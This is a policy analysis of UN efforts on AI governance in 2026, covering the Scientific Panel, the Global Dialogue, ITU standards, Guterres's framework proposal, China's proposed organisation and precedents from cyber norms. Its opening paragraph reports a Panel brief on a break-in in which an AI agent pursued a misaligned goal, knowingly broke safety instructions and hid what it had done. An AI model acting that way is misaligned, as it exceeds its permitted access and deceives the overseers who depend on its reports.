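The Panel next published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: an agent with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. The most obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own,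 knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, which better passwords would do little to prevent.

The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. A day later, the Panel also warned against "apocalyptic" talk about AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

The brief came out ten weeks after the break-in, which is fast for the UN. One reason is that the Panel's findings, unlike the summaries of the UN's climate reports, do not go through government approval. Approval takes longer but makes the conclusions harder for governments to disown. The Panel relies instead on agreement among its own members. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, as quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

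Neither method gives the Panel access to information, and it cannot demand records from a developer. It could assess the Hugging Face case partly because OpenAI had published a technical report. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident and kept quiet, the Panel would have nothing to study. The ban on military subjects may also put a state's own use of AI for hacking outside the Panel's remit.

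### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference at which governments signed the UN Charter.

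The Dialogue produced a summary, which the co-chairs wrote themselves. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build the capacity to use it.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
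3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of this, but none of it covers the common tests, incident reports and capability thresholds in the Call. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil-society groups had asked for firmer language in the summary, including bans on several uses of AI, among them any that would worsen chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

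The United States and China both attended, and China's ambassador spoke about closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) describes the two powers as "technically in the room" but reluctant to make collective commitments. According to a campaigner quoted there, some major frontier developers did not attend.

Komaitis blames the weak result on the lack of a shared aim. Governments that disagreed bitterly about censorship still wanted the internet's networks to connect, but they have no comparable common purpose for AI. He also complains that the meeting gave little attention to corporate power, job losses, surveillance and military uses. The last complaint is a little unfair, because the resolution excludes military uses from its scope. He still considers it a milestone that such a divided group of governments met at all.

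*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three international lawyers for EJIL: Talk!, compared the national statements and found no common ground on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. The statements from Japan and from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. The paper described access to AI technology as the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments.

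That matters for any coalition that wants votes at the UN. Most members have no frontier developer and are more worried about being left out of the AI economy than about losing control of a model. They might support common safety tests if the same package also funded computing power and training for evaluators, just as China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after richer members promised money. A text that contained only restrictions would probably attract mainly the rich countries that already support the Call.

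### Technical standards at the ITU

The ITU held its own AI summit in Geneva the same week, where officials were frank about how little the UN can do. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

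The ITU also launched a commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is on it. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and cannot make rules, so companies risk little by joining.

The summit's technical meetings may matter more in the long run, because whoever writes a benchmark has a large say in what counts as safe. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn that standard into a working test system.

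ITU standards are voluntary, but world trade rules require governments to base their technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. A benchmark written largely by Chinese experts could therefore influence the rules for robots or cars in countries that never voted for it. Almost all of the Call's signatories are ITU members, so they could send their own evaluators to these meetings now.

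### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety conference in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", as quoted by Arab News. He wanted it backed by independent and credible oversight. He had proposed such a framework at the General Assembly in September, according to ITWeb, along with shared safety information, cooperation on testing and a "responsible pacing" of development, but without the one-year deadline.

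Guterres can propose a framework, but only governments can adopt one. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are the most obvious people to start a draft, because they must already consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance under the 2025 resolution.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have answered Guterres directly by 5 December. Four days before the speech, Trump had said he would not allow "globalist regulation", so he would probably object. China generally supports a central role for the UN, but independent oversight could mean foreign evaluators, which its own proposals have avoided. The companies are also divided. The Brussels Times points out that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to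 continue at full speed.

A weak version of the framework might get further. In 2023 the US government's own standards agency published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to help organisations identify, measure and reduce risks. American officials would find it harder to describe a UN text as a foreign scheme if it borrowed from that document. But such a text would be little more than advice, and Guterres's demand for independent oversight would probably be dropped first.

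### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also proposed a new body outside the UN system. Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and the Chinese government suggested basing it there. President Xi promoted the idea at that autumn's APEC summit in South Korea. The organization would help countries share AI technology, train people in developing countries, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. The 2025 proposal left open how members would vote and who would pay.

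An action plan that China published on the same day as Li's announcement supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance and endorsed both the Panel and the Dialogue. Even so, the new organisation would overlap with the Dialogue on access and training and with the ITU on standards, and it would compete with both for money and for the attention of developing countries. It would compete much less with the Panel, and it could not replace the Security Council.

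The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, shows how this could turn out. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Australia joined anyway. The bank has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank and did not replace it. Its European members pressed for ordinary lending standards, but China kept more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions.

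Middle powers that joined China's AI organisation early could likewise influence its rules, and they would have a regular way to reach Chinese officials and perhaps Chinese developers. But China could cite the organisation as proof that it was cooperating and use that to resist inspections elsewhere. Governments could reduce this risk by making their membership conditional on a specific commitment, such as a duty to report serious incidents to all members.

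### The UN talks on cyberspace

The UN has dealt with a similar problem before. Russia first proposed UN talks on information security in 1998, and from 2004 small groups of government experts met to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of 20 experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure by digital means.

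On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. On the same day, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Even a norm that every major power has accepted may not change how those powers act.

The next group of experts failed to agree in June 2017. Its members disagreed mainly over how existing law applies to cyberattacks, including whether a state may respond to one in self-defence. Western governments wanted the text to confirm that it may. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China were widely reported to have also resisted.

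In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, and the Assembly approved it by 119 votes to 46. The United States proposed another small group of experts, which the Assembly approved by 138 to 12. Many countries voted for both, and for more than a year diplomats had to attend two sets of meetings on much the same subject. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and largely confirmed the norms of 2015.

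A second open working group produced the directory of emergency contacts in 2024. In July 2025 it agreed to replace the temporary groups with one permanent mechanism, which was to start work in 2026. Governments took ten years to go from agreed norms to a permanent body, and Guterres has given them one year to agree on AI.

### Whether to start without the main rivals

The cyber talks partly support the view that norms need the participation of the main rivals. The 2015 text carries weight because the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. When the EU complained in 2021 about hacking from Chinese territory, it could point out that such hacking violated norms China had endorsed, an argument it could not have made from a text the EU had drafted on its own.

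But countries that did not wait contributed a good deal to the permanent mechanism. In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace (not to be confused with the 2026 Paris Call on AI) with about 50 other governments and hundreds of companies and other organisations. The United States joined three years later, after a change of president, but Russia and China never did. In 2020 France, Egypt and about 40 other states also proposed a permanent UN programme on cybersecurity, and the 2025 agreement kept several of their ideas.

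The nuclear ban treaty is a reason not to expect too much from this method. In July 2017, 122 states adopted it at the UN, but no nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has given up any warheads because of it.

The difference is partly due to what absent states would have to do to join. A government could join the 2018 Paris Call without giving up anything it valued, so a new American president could sign easily. Joining the nuclear ban requires nuclear-armed states to disarm. An AI agreement that provides for incident reports and a contact point is much closer to the Paris Call, while one that limits training runs is closer to the nuclear ban.

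Participation by the United States and China also matters more for rules that regulate their own behaviour. A norm that states should stop AI agents on their territory from attacking foreign hospitals does little until both countries accept it, because most frontier agents come from their companies. Other governments could start on a common format for incident reports now, without them, and take the norm to the UN, where both powers can at least hear the arguments.

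Waiting for both rivals would also do more harm on AI than it did in cyberspace. The United States, Russia and China all wanted a say in the cyber rules and argued over which UN group should write them. The US government rejects international AI governance altogether, so a coalition that waits for Washington may wait until at least January 2029, when the next president takes office. A text agreed before then would give that president something to join, although the next administration may well be just as hostile.

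### Prospects for each body

Several events in 2027 will show how much support each kind of forum has.

| Date | Event | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Whether Guterres's framework remains a priority |
| All of 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 | Whether the United States and China accept any joint text on AI |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Whether governments agree on priorities |
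| June 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Whether the Call gains signatories |
| From September 2027 | The General Assembly reviews its 2024 digital agreement, the Global Digital Compact | Whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue |
| 23 November 2027 | Guterres's deadline | Whether any framework exists |

Published forecasts are mostly pessimistic and given in words rather than numbers. Besides Lamanauskas, Stokel-Walker quotes Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE, who thought a treaty before the second Dialogue would be "difficult". The percentages below are only rough judgements based on the voting rules and the record so far.

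| Body | Outcome | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Place to talk | The Assembly keeps the Dialogue going after the review | 95% |
| Place to talk | Governments agree on a UN text that calls for AI incident reporting by the end of 2027 | 25% |
| Scientific panel | The Assembly keeps the Panel going after the review | 90% |
| Agency | The UN has a body that sets AI safety standards but can't inspect, by the end of 2030 | 20% |
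| Agency | An international body has the right to inspect frontier laboratories in the United States or China, by the end of 2030 | 2% |
| Security Council | It adopts a binding resolution on AI by the end of 2028 | 5% |

The Dialogue is the safest of the four, because the United States would need dozens of allies to end it and had one in February. The Dialogue's content is much less certain. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The consultations they lead are the first real chance for governments to negotiate a text. UN diplomats usually look for consensus, which lets one determined delegation weaken the wording. The United States also has some influence as the host country, because foreign delegates need American visas. A 1947 agreement obliges it to admit people on UN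 business, but in 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian leaders who were due at the General Assembly.

The Panel depends more on money and reputation than on votes. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and a serious error in it would give the US government an easy argument against the Panel. Funding from a few friendly governments is enough for now, since the work mainly requires the members' time. With a larger budget, the Panel could commission its own tests of released models, but the Assembly would first have to change the Panel's mandate, which covers only existing research.

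An agency like the nuclear inspectorate, as Støre's comparison suggests, has the worst prospects of the bodies that do not yet exist. The United States rejects it outright, and China has never offered the access it would need. A disaster could change both positions, as Wilkinson and colleagues argue. A modest office that published test methods and collected incident reports is more realistic, and a majority in the Assembly could create one, but it would have only the information that companies and governments chose to send.

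Britain could try to prepare some of this in the G20, whose presidency the United States will hand over after this month's summit in Miami. The G20 also seeks consensus but doesn't always reach it. In November 2025 its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the meeting and objected to the text. When the United States took over the presidency, it left South Africa out. Britain depends heavily on American intelligence and trade, so it will probably prefer a narrow text acceptable to Washington over a broad one that isn't.

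The Security Council will go on discussing AI, since holding a meeting takes little effort and no member can veto it. The best precedent for a binding decision is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004 after investigators had exposed a Pakistani scientist's trade in nuclear technology. It requires every state to outlaw helping terrorists get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require laws against using AI to build biological weapons, without creating a new agency or sending foreign inspectors into laboratories. Trump has shown some interest in the subject. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. But Russia also has a veto and has blocked attempts to strengthen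 the ban, so agreement between the United States and China would not be enough.
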